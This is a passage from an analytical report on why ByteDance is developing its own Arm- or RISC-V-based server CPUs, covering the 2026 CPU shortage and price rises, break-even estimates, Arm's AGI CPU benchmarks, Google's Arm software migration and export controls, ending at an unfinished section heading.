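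Spell, ByteDance's planned personal agent, could reach many more people. ByteDance began developing Spell in April 2026, continuing its work on a phone assistant, and planned to combine it with Doubao, according to IT之家's *消息称字节、腾讯加速个人 AI 智能体研发，追赶 Meta Muse*, which cites the Chinese business magazine Caixin. City News Service reports that Spell will plan and carry out tasks across several apps. As of 11 November, ByteDance had not announced which apps Spell could use or where it would launch, according to Exame's *Dona do TikTok prepara IA que executa tarefas no celular* (2026).

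Spell's effect on ByteDance's data centers will depend on where it carries out tasks. If it operates the apps on a person's phone, the phone's processor will do much of the work that a sandbox would otherwise do. If it opens a browser or a virtual phone in the cloud for each user, ByteDance will have to supply the CPU cores and memory.

Training also requires CPUs, a demand that users' token counts don't measure. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times and learns from the results, and a coding model needs sandboxes to run those attempts. Li and colleagues describe a system at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that coordinates sandboxes with this kind of training. ByteDance also trains its own models, so it may need many CPUs for agents that customers never use.

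## Why not keep buying CPUs from Intel and AMD?

ByteDance can keep buying CPUs, but in 2026 they became much more expensive and sometimes took months to arrive. If it designed its own, it would avoid paying Intel's or AMD's profit on each chip. The savings could cover the cost of the design after roughly 40,000 to 120,000 chips, a number that a company of ByteDance's size could plausibly use. But its own chip might not end the delays, because it would need the same kind of scarce production capacity as AMD's CPUs. Intel also expects more supply in the second half of 2027, just when ByteDance hopes to begin mass production.

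### Longer waits and higher prices

Before the AI boom, a server CPU usually arrived one to two weeks after it was ordered, Kundu reports in *CPU prices jump 20% since March*, citing Nikkei Asia. In February 2026, Reuters reported that Intel had warned Chinese customers of waits of up to six months and that some AMD products took eight to ten weeks. Intel was rationing its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons, older models of its main server CPU, according to the Reuters text in RTÉ's *Intel, AMD notify customers in China of lengthy waits for CPUs*. The article names Alibaba and Tencent as customers in China but doesn't mention ByteDance, and nobody seems to have reported how long ByteDance has waited.

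The shortage had several causes. Intel had trouble with its manufacturing yield, the share of chips that work. AMD depends on TSMC, which was giving priority to AI chips. AI agents were adding to demand, and so were early orders. A distributor told Reuters that when memory prices began to climb in China in late 2025, customers ordered CPUs sooner so that they could buy memory for the same servers before prices rose further.

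Prices kept rising, although a shortage caused mainly by those early orders should have faded within months. In February, one person told Reuters that Intel's server products in China generally cost over 10% more. In the spring, Kundu reported that server CPU prices had risen by 10–20% since March. In late May, Mo and Potkin reported the quarterly increases of 10% to 35%. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had called the global CPU market "tight" a week earlier. Intel told Reuters it had changed some prices because of demand, material costs and market conditions, but gave no figures.

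If such increases recur, they compound. Two rises of 10% would make a chip 21% more expensive, and two of 35% would make it 82% more expensive. However, Mo and Potkin wrote for Reuters only that the increases had come "in recent months". The Next Web's *ByteDance is building its own CPUs on Arm and RISC-V* changed this to "successive recent quarters".

A later Reuters report suggests that prices did not regularly rise by 35% a quarter. In July, one source said that some server CPU prices in China had risen by more than 40% since the start of the year, according to Khaleej Times' *Intel, AMD sign long-term server CPU deals with Chinese clients* (2026). A 40% rise over two quarters averages about 18% a quarter. The same source said some products were rising by more than 10% a month. At 10% a month, prices rise 33% in three months, so a 35% rise in one quarter is believable for certain models.

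In the second quarter of 2026, the average selling price in Intel's data-center business was 48% higher than a year before, while server volume rose by only 9%, according to Futurum Group's *Intel Q2 FY 2026*. Part of that increase came from customers choosing more expensive models, so the prices of individual models rose by less on average. On 23 July, Intel's finance chief, Dave Zinsner, attributed higher average prices across the company to both the change in models and "pricing actions" (*CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments*, 2026). Earlier that month, Intel had confirmed price increases of more than $1,000 on some Xeons (Shilov, *Intel confirms price hikes on select consumer and server CPUs*, 2026).

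The shortage was still going on in December. In National Business Daily's *AI服务器涨价背后* (2026), Hou Wenjie, who helps run a Shanghai think tank, said that Intel and AMD had sold all the server CPUs they could make and that Intel had raised prices by about another 10% during 2026. Hou added that AMD's chips were selling at a large premium on the open market.

The evidence about AMD is less consistent. Su said in November that demand exceeded supply. But Dominic Daninger of Nor-Tech, a small American server builder, said AMD's server CPUs were readily available and memory was harder to get, according to Arab48's *مبيعات مراكز البيانات تقفز 97% وتدفع نمو إيرادات "إيه إم دي"* (2026). Both could be right, since a small company may easily find a few hundred chips when a hyperscaler can't find tens of thousands. The six-month delivery time for CPUs dates from early 2026 and may no longer hold, and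 neither Hou nor Daninger gave a current one.

Buyers can secure a supply of CPUs without designing their own. According to Khaleej Times, Intel and AMD have been signing longer purchase agreements with Chinese server customers, mostly for about a year, and have discussed two years or more with some. These agreements typically fix the number of chips but not the price, so with one ByteDance could avoid a shortage and still face price increases. It isn't public whether ByteDance has signed one.

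### Will the shortage last until ByteDance's chip is ready?

Intel expects its supply problems to remain particularly severe in the first half of 2027. It is converting part of its Oregon operations to make more server CPUs from the second half of the year, when it also expects about 40% more substrates, the small boards on which it mounts its chips. New capacity in Ireland should follow by the end of 2027. Tom's Hardware reports these plans in *Intel shifts production capacity from consumer to server CPUs*.

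ByteDance's target for mass production, Chen reported in June, is also the second half of 2027. Even if the project runs on time, the new chip will arrive after the worst months of the shortage. It could enter service just as Intel has more CPUs to sell and less reason to raise prices.

Demand may grow enough to absorb the new supply. Intel expects demand to remain strong into 2028. According to Business Today's *Intel is diverting chip making capacity to meet AI demand*, AMD forecasts that the server CPU market will exceed $120 billion a year by 2030, and Counterpoint Research puts data-center CPU revenue at about $235 billion in 2031. The Counterpoint figure would be around seven times the 2025 level. Intel and AMD benefit when customers expect a long shortage and sign long contracts, which is a reason for some caution about their forecasts.

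Jon Peddie Research has found a sign of weaker demand. It reported that the ratio of CPUs to GPUs in cloud inference systems fell in the third quarter of 2026, according to IT之家's *JPR 数据：全球 PC 客户端 CPU 出货量 2026Q3 同比 -6.5%、环比 -3.4%*. If this means fewer CPUs for each GPU, it contradicts TrendForce's expectation that the ratio will rise. But one quarter is too little to settle the matter, and total server CPU shipments still rose 23.4% over the year.

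### How many chips would ByteDance need to break even?

Most of the cost of designing a CPU is the same whether the company makes a thousand of them or a million. The manufacturing cost comes again with every chip. A company recovers its design cost when it has saved enough on individual chips:

**number of chips = fixed design cost ÷ (purchase price − own unit cost)**

Suppose ByteDance spends $300 million to design a CPU and $3,000 to have each one made, while a comparable CPU from Intel or AMD costs $8,000. ByteDance would save $5,000 per chip and recover the design cost after $300,000,000 ÷ $5,000 = 60,000 chips.

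All three numbers are assumptions, and outsiders rarely learn the prices that large customers negotiate. The CPU team's reported size of about 200 people allows a partial check on the design cost. If each person cost $250,000 a year, three years of work would come to $150 million, leaving another $150 million for design licenses, software tools, outside partners and trial production.

The next table changes the assumptions.

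| Case | Design cost | Purchase price | Own unit cost | Chips to break even |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting assumptions | $300 million | $8,000 | $3,000 | 60,000 |
| Purchase price rises 10% | $300 million | $8,800 | $3,000 | 51,700 |
| Purchase price rises 35% | $300 million | $10,800 | $3,000 | 38,500 |
| Purchase price and unit cost both rise 35% | $300 million | $10,800 | $4,050 | 44,400 |
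| Unit cost based on AMD's gross margin | $300 million | $8,000 | $3,680 | 69,400 |
| Purchase price falls 25% | $300 million | $6,000 | $3,000 | 100,000 |
| Design cost doubles | $600 million | $8,000 | $3,000 | 120,000 |

A single 35% price increase by Intel or AMD reduces the number of chips needed by more than a third. This supports the claim by Reuters' sources that the price rises led ByteDance to speed up its project. But foundries and suppliers of other parts can raise prices too, and ByteDance would have to pay those increases itself.

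Public accounts can help replace only one of the assumptions, the unit cost. AMD's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was 54% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Arab48. At that margin, an $8,000 chip would have a direct cost of $3,680. AMD is a useful comparison because it also pays a foundry to make its chips. But the margin covers the whole company, including games and PC chips, and may be higher for server CPUs. ByteDance would probably order fewer chips than AMD and have less bargaining power with a foundry. It might also have to pay a partner's profit on each chip.

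For its data-center business, Intel instead reports operating margin, the share of sales left after production, research and other running costs. This margin rose from 23.4% to 41.5% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to Mynavi News' *米Intel決算、21％増収も10〜12月期見通し届かず PC低迷で時間外株価は一時21％安* (2026). On $8,000 of sales, that is an increase in profit from $1,872 to $3,320. ByteDance could not save the whole margin, because it would have running costs of its own.

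The rise in Intel's margin also helps explain the price increases. Intel's costs per dollar of sales fell, even though it blamed the increases partly on material costs. Tom's Hardware reports that the manufacturing process behind Intel's main server CPU became about 15% cheaper between the first quarter of 2026 and October. Much of what customers now pay is therefore extra profit, which Intel could give up if it had to compete harder for orders. ByteDance would then save less by making its own CPUs. If the $8,000 price fell by a quarter, the break-even point would rise to 100,000 chips.

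ByteDance could probably use 60,000 of its own CPUs. Jon Peddie Research reported that 8.13 million server CPUs were shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, so 60,000 is about 0.7% of one quarter's shipments. ByteDance's own purchases are not public, but if it bought 100,000 servers a year with two CPUs each, 60,000 chips would replace 30% of the CPUs it buys in a year.

Agents alone might not need enough CPUs for ByteDance to break even on its own chip. If all of Doubao's tokens went to agent tasks and the agents shared cores, their sandboxes would need about 16,000 CPUs on the highest estimate in the previous section. ByteDance would break even much sooner if it also used the chip for ordinary work, such as running Douyin and its recommendation systems. The Reuters source who mentioned "internal operations" may have had this broader use in mind.

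### Costs and benefits that the formula omits

The calculation assumes that a ByteDance CPU does as much work as one from Intel or AMD, which a company's first widely used design may not. If it did only three-quarters as much, ByteDance would need four of its own chips to replace three purchased ones, raising the cost per CPU replaced from $3,000 to $4,000. It would then have to install 100,000 chips, replacing 75,000 purchased CPUs, to recover the $300 million.

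Those additional chips would also need more servers and electricity, and perhaps more memory. TechRadar's *AI server giants including HPE, Dell and more are reportedly hiking prices* cites a Financial Times report that servers built mainly around CPUs had at least tripled in price because memory had become so expensive. A cheaper CPU would not reduce ByteDance's spending on memory, and a slower one could increase it if the company had to fill more servers with memory to do the same work.

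ByteDance would also have to pay engineers to adapt and test x86 programs for the new chip, then maintain both versions for as long as it used both kinds of server. At $250,000 a year each, 200 engineers working on this for two years would add $100 million, or 20,000 chips, to the starting case.

A faulty first chip could be more expensive still. If a redesign cost $50 million, the break-even point would rise from 60,000 to 70,000 chips, which ByteDance could easily manage. The delay might matter more. If ByteDance had planned to install 60,000 chips a year, a six-month delay would force it to buy 30,000 more CPUs from Intel and AMD, reducing its savings that year by $150 million. ByteDance might recover some of this by using the design for longer, but newer Intel and AMD CPUs would offer better value by then.

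ByteDance would also have to estimate how many chips it would need. Intel and AMD can sell surplus chips to other customers, but ByteDance could not if it used its chips only in its own data centers. If 10,000 chips costing $3,000 each sat idle, ByteDance would lose $30 million and have to use another 6,000 chips to make up for the loss.

However, the formula leaves out the cost of going without CPUs. If ByteDance's accelerators were waiting for CPUs, as in the experiments by Chung and colleagues, an additional supply could be worth having even at the full $8,000. This benefit depends on the chip arriving during a shortage, so a delay would hurt ByteDance here too.

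Having an alternative could also help ByteDance bargain with Intel and AMD. If it buys 200,000 CPUs a year at $8,000 each, a 5% discount would save it $80 million annually. Such a discount seems very unlikely while both suppliers can sell everything they make, but it becomes more likely when supply recovers.

### The experience of other hyperscalers

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Alibaba already design their own CPUs. TrendForce expects Arm-based CPUs to exceed 20% of the server market in 2026, up from just over 10% in 2025, and to reach 30% in 2027. It also estimates that total server CPU shipments will grow by 31% in 2026. If both forecasts hold, shipments of Arm-based CPUs will grow to about two and a half times their 2025 level in 2026, while x86 shipments will grow by around 16%.

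The hyperscalers' own chips are a large part of this growth, though their scale varies. Amazon continues to introduce its Graviton CPUs. Google's Axion has reached large-volume shipments and Microsoft's Cobalt 100 has entered mass production, according to 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：估今年Server CPU出貨年增31% 明年突破40%*. TrendForce expects Alibaba's next Yitian CPUs, the 720 and 730, to help drive growth in 2027. But the totals also include CPUs that Nvidia and Arm sell to other companies, so they don't measure the hyperscalers' own chips alone.

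Rental prices don't show how much money the hyperscalers have saved by developing their own CPUs. Hyperscalers often advertise better performance for the price, but each sets the rental prices for both its own CPUs and those it has bought. A company can charge less for its own chip to attract users, even if the chip isn't much cheaper to make. The hyperscalers' continued investment is better evidence of savings, because a company that had lost money on its first CPU would have little reason to expand production unless it also valued greater independence from its suppliers.

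Even this evidence comes from companies whose projects succeeded, and most of them can spread the design cost over a very large cloud business. Alibaba may be the closest comparison, since it is also Chinese and runs both a cloud business and large consumer services. ByteDance has a cloud business too, Volcano Engine, but the Reuters source mentioned only internal use for ByteDance's CPU.

None of these companies seems close to ending its CPU purchases. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told analysts in April that Google had signed a multi-year deal with Intel. Kovar reports in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (2026) that Su said in November hyperscalers had installed substantial numbers of AMD's EPYC server CPUs during the third quarter. OpenAI chose EPYC chips to accompany its first custom accelerators, although TrendForce expects OpenAI's own CPU to enter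 mass production in 2027.

Custom chips from hyperscalers seem unlikely to drive up Intel's and AMD's prices during a shortage, because if ByteDance bought 60,000 fewer CPUs, another customer would probably take them. Once supply exceeds demand, Intel would have more reason to cut its prices than to raise them, at least while its margin stays near 40%. The Next Web instead expects a spiral in which high prices drive hyperscalers to design their own chips, and Intel and AMD then have to raise prices again because they have fewer sales to cover their factory costs.

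### Would ByteDance get its chips any sooner?

A company that designs its own CPU still needs a foundry to make it, and foundries are short of capacity too. Kundu reports that Intel, AMD and Nvidia are competing for space on TSMC's 3-nanometer production lines for their new CPUs. According to TrendForce, the shortage at TSMC has limited how many additional orders AMD can fill. If ByteDance wanted to use the same process, it would join the queue behind these companies. An older process might have more room but would produce a weaker chip.

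ByteDance would need other scarce parts too. Intel can't make as many server CPUs as it wants even when it has enough wafers, because it is also short of substrates. Su said AMD was working with suppliers to secure substrates, packaging and memory along with its wafers. So a foundry contract alone would not guarantee ByteDance finished CPUs or complete servers.

With its own CPUs, ByteDance would avoid paying the profit that Intel or AMD adds to the manufacturing cost, even if its own chips took just as long to arrive. It would also have more control over supply. AMD has to divide its capacity between CPUs and accelerators and among many customers, and ByteDance cannot decide its priority among them. If ByteDance booked its own manufacturing capacity, directly or through a partner, it would know that every working chip was going to its data centers.

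Its own chip could also make ByteDance less dependent on Intel's factories. If TSMC or Samsung made the chip, problems at an Intel plant would not affect its production. The world's total supply of CPUs might not grow much, since the foundry could have used the same capacity to make another company's chip, but ByteDance would still have more of them.

A market forecast for the last quarter of 2026 suggests that having another source of CPUs helps a hyperscaler during a shortage. The research firm DIGITIMES expected the large American cloud companies to buy 13% more servers than in the third quarter, despite the continuing x86 shortage, because new Arm-based models were arriving in volume. It expected combined shipments from Dell, Supermicro and HPE to fall by 6.5%, partly because the three companies lacked parts for general-purpose servers. Both estimates appear in 聯合新聞網's *研調：2026年第3季全球伺服器出貨季減0.8%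 第4季Arm架構新機放量*.

ByteDance doesn't necessarily have to design its own CPUs. Google's new servers use its own CPU, but Meta, which DIGITIMES expects to be the largest buyer, is adding servers with Nvidia's Grace. Google and Nvidia are established foundry customers with large orders, so ByteDance might not get capacity on similar terms, and the US rules of November 2026 may prevent some foundries from making its chip. The expected saving on each CPU is therefore a stronger reason for the project than faster delivery.

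### ByteDance's spending plans

There is less doubt that ByteDance can afford to develop a CPU. The Next Web reported in May that the company's 2026 budget for AI infrastructure had grown by 25% to around 200 billion yuan ($29.4 billion). This implies a previous figure of 160 billion yuan, most likely from an earlier version of the 2026 plan that the larger budget appears to have replaced.

A third figure is harder to compare with the other two. In November, City News Service reported that ByteDance would invest up to $70 billion over the next three years. At The Next Web's exchange rate of about 6.8 yuan to the dollar, $70 billion is about 476 billion yuan, or about 159 billion a year. Before the report, co-founder Zhang Yiming had spoken at an internal meeting about closing the gap with American AI laboratories.

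The annual amount is close to the old budget of 160 billion yuan, but this is probably a coincidence. If the plan covered the same things as the 2026 budget, ByteDance would be planning to cut annual spending by at least a fifth, which would be strange for a company whose AI traffic grew more than tenfold in a year. The $70 billion is more likely for a narrower purpose, such as developing better models, and excludes some of the infrastructure that serves users. City News Service does not say what the figure includes. The plans may also overlap, so adding them could count the same data centers twice.

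The assumed design cost of $300 million would be about 1% of the $29.4 billion AI infrastructure budget, so even a large overrun would not strain ByteDance's finances. No public figure separates CPUs from the rest of that budget. If they accounted for 5% of it, or 10 billion yuan, a 35% price increase would cost the company another 3.5 billion yuan, about $515 million. One year of higher prices could then cost more than the assumed design. The increase would still be less than 2% of the AI infrastructure budget, so The Next Web exaggerates when it calls building in-house a "balance-sheet imperative".

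## What would choosing Arm or RISC-V involve?

Arm would probably get ByteDance a competitive CPU sooner, while RISC-V would leave it less dependent on a foreign supplier. Arm sells ready-made designs for large parts of a chip, and much server software already runs on its instruction set, but export controls prevent it from licensing its fastest core designs to Chinese companies. RISC-V is free to use, but ByteDance would have to find or design a core good enough for a server. Either way, ByteDance would have to move its software off x86. Google has done this on a very large scale, and most of the changes were small and repetitive.

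### Why not build an x86 chip?

An x86 CPU would run ByteDance's existing programs unchanged. But Intel and AMD hold patents on x86, which they license to each other, and neither offers a general license to newcomers. Patents last about 20 years, so those on the oldest instructions have expired, but programs for today's servers often use newer instructions.

The few Chinese makers of x86 chips gained access to the architecture through partnerships. Zhaoxin worked with VIA, a Taiwanese company that already had a license, and Hygon formed joint ventures with AMD in 2016. The US government put Hygon on a trade blacklist in 2019, so ByteDance has little chance of a similar deal.

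### What Arm sells

For most of its history, Arm has sold designs rather than chips. Customers usually sign a multi-year license and then pay a royalty on every chip, according to Arm's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026). A company that wants an Arm-based server CPU can start from four products.

| Product | What the buyer gets | What the buyer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
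| Instruction-set license | The right to design its own cores that run Arm programs | Design the cores and the rest of the chip |
| Core design | A finished design for one core | Connect many cores to each other and to memory |
| Compute subsystem (CSS) | Many cores, already connected and tested together | Choose the configuration, add other parts and arrange manufacturing |
| AGI CPU | A complete chip | Put it in servers |

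Arm's royalties for individual server chips are rarely public, but its fees have risen with Armv9, its current generation of technology, according to heise online's *ARM*. If ByteDance paid a royalty of $400 per chip, its saving under the previous section's starting assumptions would fall from $5,000 per chip to $4,600. It would then break even after about 65,200 chips instead of 60,000, so the royalty alone is a weak reason to avoid Arm.

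Arm's most useful product for a newcomer is probably a compute subsystem, because Arm has already done the difficult work of making a hundred cores share memory quickly and without errors. Arm wrote in a letter to shareholders that customers buy these subsystems to speed up development and reduce risk.

Tom's Hardware's *Arm debuts next-gen semi-custom Neoverse CSS N4 'Ranger' platform* describes Arm's latest subsystem, the Neoverse CSS N4. A customer can choose from 8 to 128 cores per die (a single piece of silicon), set the amount of cache, and join several dies into a larger CPU. The N2, the previous subsystem in the article's comparison, had at most 64 cores. Arm built the N4 for TSMC's N3P, a 3-nanometer process, so ByteDance would have to adapt the design if it couldn't use TSMC.

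The N4 belongs to Arm's N series, whose cores are meant to do the most work per watt, while V-series cores are meant for maximum speed. Amazon and Google use V-series cores in their CPUs, but Arm can't license these to Chinese chip designers. N-series cores are still useful in server CPUs. Microsoft built its Cobalt 100 with them, although it switched to the V series for the Cobalt 200.

The AGI CPU, which Arm announced in March 2026, is the first chip the company has sold as its own product. Despite the name, it is an ordinary server CPU, with up to 136 V-series cores. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), it consists of two chiplets, smaller dies that work together as one processor, which TSMC makes on its N3P process. Each chiplet has 70 cores, so the pair has at least four spares, and Arm can still sell a chip with a few defective cores.

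AMD, Intel and Nvidia put the cores on different chiplets from the connections to memory and other devices. Arm's AGI chip puts them on the same chiplet, which shortens the path to memory but gives up some of the manufacturing advantages of smaller, specialized pieces. ByteDance's Volcano Engine is one of the chip's first two Chinese customers, according to Caixin's *Arm Lands Lenovo, ByteDance Unit as First China Customers for AGI Chip* (2026).

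### How fast is the AGI CPU?

At the launch, Arm claimed that a rack of AGI CPUs would deliver more than twice the performance of a rack of the latest x86 systems. The claim was based on internal estimates, according to Awad's *Announcing Arm AGI CPU*, the company's announcement. In October, Arm published tests against AMD's 128-core EPYC 9755 server CPU. The table gives the results from Tom's Hardware's *Arm claims AGI CPU delivers double the performance per rack*, with AMD's performance set to 1.

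| Workload | Per chip, measured | Per rack, modeled |
|---|---:|---:|
| MySQL (database) | 0.88 | 1.43 |
| NGINX (web requests) | 1.20 | 1.95 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (agents' command-line tasks) | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| SWE-bench replay (agents' software repairs) | 1.13 | 2.00 |
| Milvus (document search) | 0.95 | 1.54 |
| vLLM (CPU work in serving a model) | 1.16 | 1.88 |
| fastText (learning word representations) | 1.97 | 3.19 |
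| Average | 1.20 | 1.99 |

A 20% lead per chip becomes a twofold lead per rack because the Arm servers use less power. The rack figure is a calculation, and nobody measured it on full racks. Arm assumed a rack with 24 kilowatts of power and set aside about 8% for networking and power distribution. It estimated that an AMD server needs 1,700 watts and that its own needs 950 or 1,050, depending on the version of the chip. The rack can therefore power 13 AMD servers, but 23 or 21 Arm servers. For the software repairs, the calculation is 1.13 × 23 ÷ 13 = 2.00.

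Arm's Ravi Malhotra defended this approach by saying that comparing two single CPUs can't show energy efficiency, server cost or how many servers fit in a rack (彦秋, 2026, *用AGI CPU切入智能体AI基础设施，Arm押注"机架效率"的胜负手*). The approach is reasonable for a data center that is short of power, but it makes the result depend heavily on the power estimates.

The average also depends on one unusual result, fastText. Without it, the lead per chip falls from 20% to about 7%, and the modeled performance per rack falls from 1.99 to 1.79 times AMD's. The Arm chip led by 9% and 13% in the two agent tests, which are more relevant to ByteDance.

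Memory could reduce the advantage further. Arm's model allots memory by thread, and an AMD core can run two threads at once, so each AMD server gets about 2 terabytes and each Arm server about 1. With equal memory per core, AMD's servers needed less power and Arm's lead per rack fell to 1.81.

However, the AMD servers' extra memory may be useful if agents need it. In Arm's model, a rack of 13 AMD servers has about 26 terabytes of memory, and a rack of 23 Arm servers has about 23. At 12 GB per agent, the allowance in *Beyond Energy*, the AMD rack would hold nearly 2,200 agents and the Arm rack about 1,900. The Arm rack would therefore not hold twice as many agents, though it might finish their work sooner.

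Arm paid the research firm Signal65 to check the results. Signal65 watched the tests remotely, examined the records and reproduced the calculations to within 0.5%, but it did not repeat the tests on its own machines. The two systems also ran different versions of Linux, which may account for some of the difference.

The EPYC 9755 is no longer AMD's newest server CPU. AMD's *Agentic AI* describes the next generation, the EPYC 9006, which has up to 256 cores and uses a 2-nanometer process. Arm's tests did not include the EPYC 9006. The tests are also weak evidence about a future ByteDance chip, which would probably have to use different cores.

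### What RISC-V supplies

The free RISC-V standard defines only what each instruction must do, so a chip designer still needs circuits that execute those instructions quickly. ByteDance would have to design a core or license one from another company, then connect many copies of it into a server CPU.

The standard's flexibility has also caused trouble for software. RISC-V has a small set of basic instructions and many optional ones, so a program written for one chip may not run on another. The RVA23 profile, which the standard's governing body approved in 2024, lists the instructions a chip must support to run general-purpose software. These include instructions for processing several numbers at once and for running virtual machines, which cloud companies use to keep customers' programs apart.

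Alibaba has announced the XuanTie C950, a core that meets the profile. It scored 70 on SPECint2006, a test of ordinary computing, at 3.2 gigahertz, according to CNX Software's *Alibaba XuanTie C950* (2026). Alibaba called this a record for RISC-V and said the core was three times as fast as its older C920.

The C950 can decode eight instructions at once and keep more than 1,000 in progress, according to TrendForce. The V-series cores in Arm's AGI CPU decode ten at once.

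It is hard to tell how a server built from C950 cores would perform. The C950's SPECint2006 score covers only one core, and a chip with a hundred of them could still be slow if the cores had to wait for data from memory. SPECint2006's publisher also retired the test in 2018, and server makers now normally use its successor. In *Alibaba delivers RISC-V server chip optimized to run China's top AI models*, Sharwood (2026) judged that the C950 seemed years behind Western chips.

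Alibaba's plans support caution about RISC-V. The company makes what may be the fastest RISC-V core, yet TrendForce expects its Arm-based Yitian CPUs to help drive Arm server growth in 2027. Alibaba would have less reason to continue with Arm if RISC-V were ready to take over general server work.

Designing a comparable core would also take time. Alibaba spent two years on the C950, according to Deep News' *Alibaba Unveils Next-Gen Xuantie C950 Processor with Over 3x Performance Leap* (2026), and it had already made several RISC-V cores. ByteDance has not announced a core of its own. It could try to license one from Alibaba but would depend on a direct rival in cloud computing and AI.

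Software support for RISC-V is further along than the hardware. CNX Software reports that Alibaba contributes support for its cores to the GNU and LLVM compilers, which turn source code into instructions for many kinds of processor. About 98% of the packages in Debian, a widely used version of Linux, can be built for RISC-V, though they may run slowly or be untested under heavy load.

### Moving the software

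To move a program to a new instruction set, a company normally recompiles the source code of the program and every library it uses. In principle, the programmers don't have to rewrite anything, but in practice many details complicate this.

*Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (Christopher, Crossan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google added Arm to its x86 data centers. Google had more than 100,000 software packages to consider and has ported about 30,000 so far. The researchers used an AI model to categorize the 38,156 recorded changes. About 84% affected only the files that control how Google builds, tests and releases software, while 1% were changes to the program code itself.

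Google began with a few very large systems, including its databases Spanner and Bigtable. Its engineers expected an enormous job. At first, almost nothing in a package might compile, but a simple fix to a shared library often repaired many programs. Some tests failed because they required fractions to be rounded exactly as on x86. Some programs ran out of memory because engineers had set the programs' memory limits for x86 machines.

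Differences in memory ordering can cause more dangerous errors. Suppose one core writes a result to memory and then sets a flag to show that the result is ready. On x86, another core that sees the flag will also see the new result. An Arm core may make the two changes visible in the opposite order unless the program prevents it, so the second core could read an old result. The program might work thousands of times before it fails.

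Only 12 of Google's changes dealt with this kind of problem, and they altered 49 lines in total. But Google had long used tools that find such mistakes even on x86 and had already fixed many of them, so a company with less thorough testing should expect to make more changes. RISC-V also allows reordering by default, so fixes ByteDance made for Arm would generally help there too.

After moving its largest systems to Arm, Google automated most of the work of moving the rest. One program generated thousands of small code changes and sent them to the engineers responsible for the code. Another gradually moved applications to Arm servers and watched for crashes and errors. If an application behaved worse than it had on x86, the program took it off Arm, reported the fault and tried again after 30 days. In one group of applications, this raised the share approved for Arm from 4.8% to 59.6%. Google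 had to move fewer than 2% back to x86 during early testing and fewer than 0.8% in the final phase.

Google also built an AI agent to repair failed builds and tests. It solved 30% of 245 past problems using a version of the Gemini 2.5 Flash model. Coding models have improved considerably since then, so ByteDance could probably automate more of this work.

Google kept its x86 servers and added Arm ones. Its scheduling software tracks which programs have an Arm version and sends each program to a suitable machine. The 50 largest users of computing account for only about 60% of the total, so Google also had to move many smaller programs, though not all of them, to keep the Arm servers full.

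ByteDance could use its own CPU in the same way, starting with Douyin's most heavily used services and leaving rarely changed programs on x86. It would still need enough flexible work to fill the new servers when demand for those services fell.

Google had advantages that another company may lack. It keeps billions of lines of code in one place, tests them automatically and had already run many different CPUs side by side. Christopher and colleagues do not report the cost or the number of engineers, so Google's experience can't confirm the $100 million that the previous section assumed for ByteDance. Google's experience does suggest that much of the expense would go into testing and release systems, which ByteDance could reuse for a second new instruction set.

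Sandboxes for agents are a different problem, because ByteDance doesn't control all the software in them. An agent may need a ready-made package that exists for x86 and Arm but not for RISC-V. It would then have to compile the package, which takes time and more CPU work, or run the task on another server. Arm has a clear advantage here, because many software makers already have good reason to support it. According to 彦秋, Arm told reporters that nearly half the computing power shipped to the largest hyperscalers in 2025 was Arm-based.

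### Export controls and licenses

In December 2022, the Financial Times reported that Arm had decided it couldn't sell its Neoverse V1 and V2 core designs to Alibaba. According to Reuters' *U.S., UK export controls hit China's access to Arm's chip designs* (2022), Arm had concluded that the US and Britain would refuse export licenses because the cores were too powerful. The controls followed the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which countries coordinate limits on technology with both civilian and military uses. Arm said it had a process for meeting its Chinese customers' performance needs in other ways.

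Export controls still limit which designs Arm can license in China. In its report for the year to March 2026, Arm wrote that some processors need export licenses for China, that these can be difficult to obtain, and that it licenses less powerful cores to customers there instead. ByteDance could therefore probably get an N-series core, but it is unclear which one. Arm says a 128-core N4 has twice the performance of the older N3, and there seems to be no public confirmation that it can license the N4 in China.

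The biggest change since 2022 is that Arm can sell its fastest cores in China inside a finished chip. Its chief executive, Rene Haas, said in March 2026 that the AGI CPU was eligible for sale there (Ma, 2026, *UK chip giant Arm to sell its first in-house chip in China*). Tom's Hardware's *Arm to sell its new AGI CPU in China* explains that a design would give the buyer knowledge for building advanced processors, while a finished chip falls under separate performance limits. ByteDance can therefore buy the AGI CPU, which has 136 V3 cores, but can't license the V3 core for its own chip.

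A finished chip also leaves the US and Britain with more control. If they banned further sales, ByteDance could keep using the AGI CPUs it had but could not make more. Haas thinks such a ban would be hard to write because CPUs for AI are so similar to other CPUs that the US "would have to limit everything" (Cherney, *Arm Holdings CEO says US would have difficulty banning AI CPU chip*). Haas has a commercial interest in this view, and a broad ban would be possible even if it were costly.

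An Arm license can also lead to a dispute with Arm. In March 2022, Arm ended its license with Nuvia, a chip startup that Qualcomm had bought, because Nuvia had not obtained Arm's consent to transfer the license. Arm then sued to make the two companies destroy technology they had developed under the license. A US court ruled for Qualcomm and Nuvia in September 2025, and Arm appealed. According to the annual report, Qualcomm's separate case against Arm was expected to reach trial in the last quarter of 2026. Chen reported that ByteDance is working with Qualcomm on the CPU. If the chip used Qualcomm's own Arm cores, ByteDance would depend on Qualcomm's license as well.

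RISC-V carries less of this risk, since no single company can cancel the right to use it. The organization that manages the standard moved its legal home from the US to Switzerland in 2020 to reassure members about trade restrictions. US politicians have still tried to limit China's use of RISC-V. In October 2023, Michael McCaul, who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Americans should need an export license to work with Chinese organizations on it. The Commerce Department said in 2024 that it was reviewing the risks. No general ban seems to have followed.

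Such a rule could stop American companies from selling RISC-V cores to ByteDance or helping it with a design, and it could make cooperation on shared software harder. It could not take back the specification, which anyone can already download. Foundries have to follow export rules whichever instruction set a chip uses, so RISC-V would not solve ByteDance's manufacturing problem.

### One design or two?

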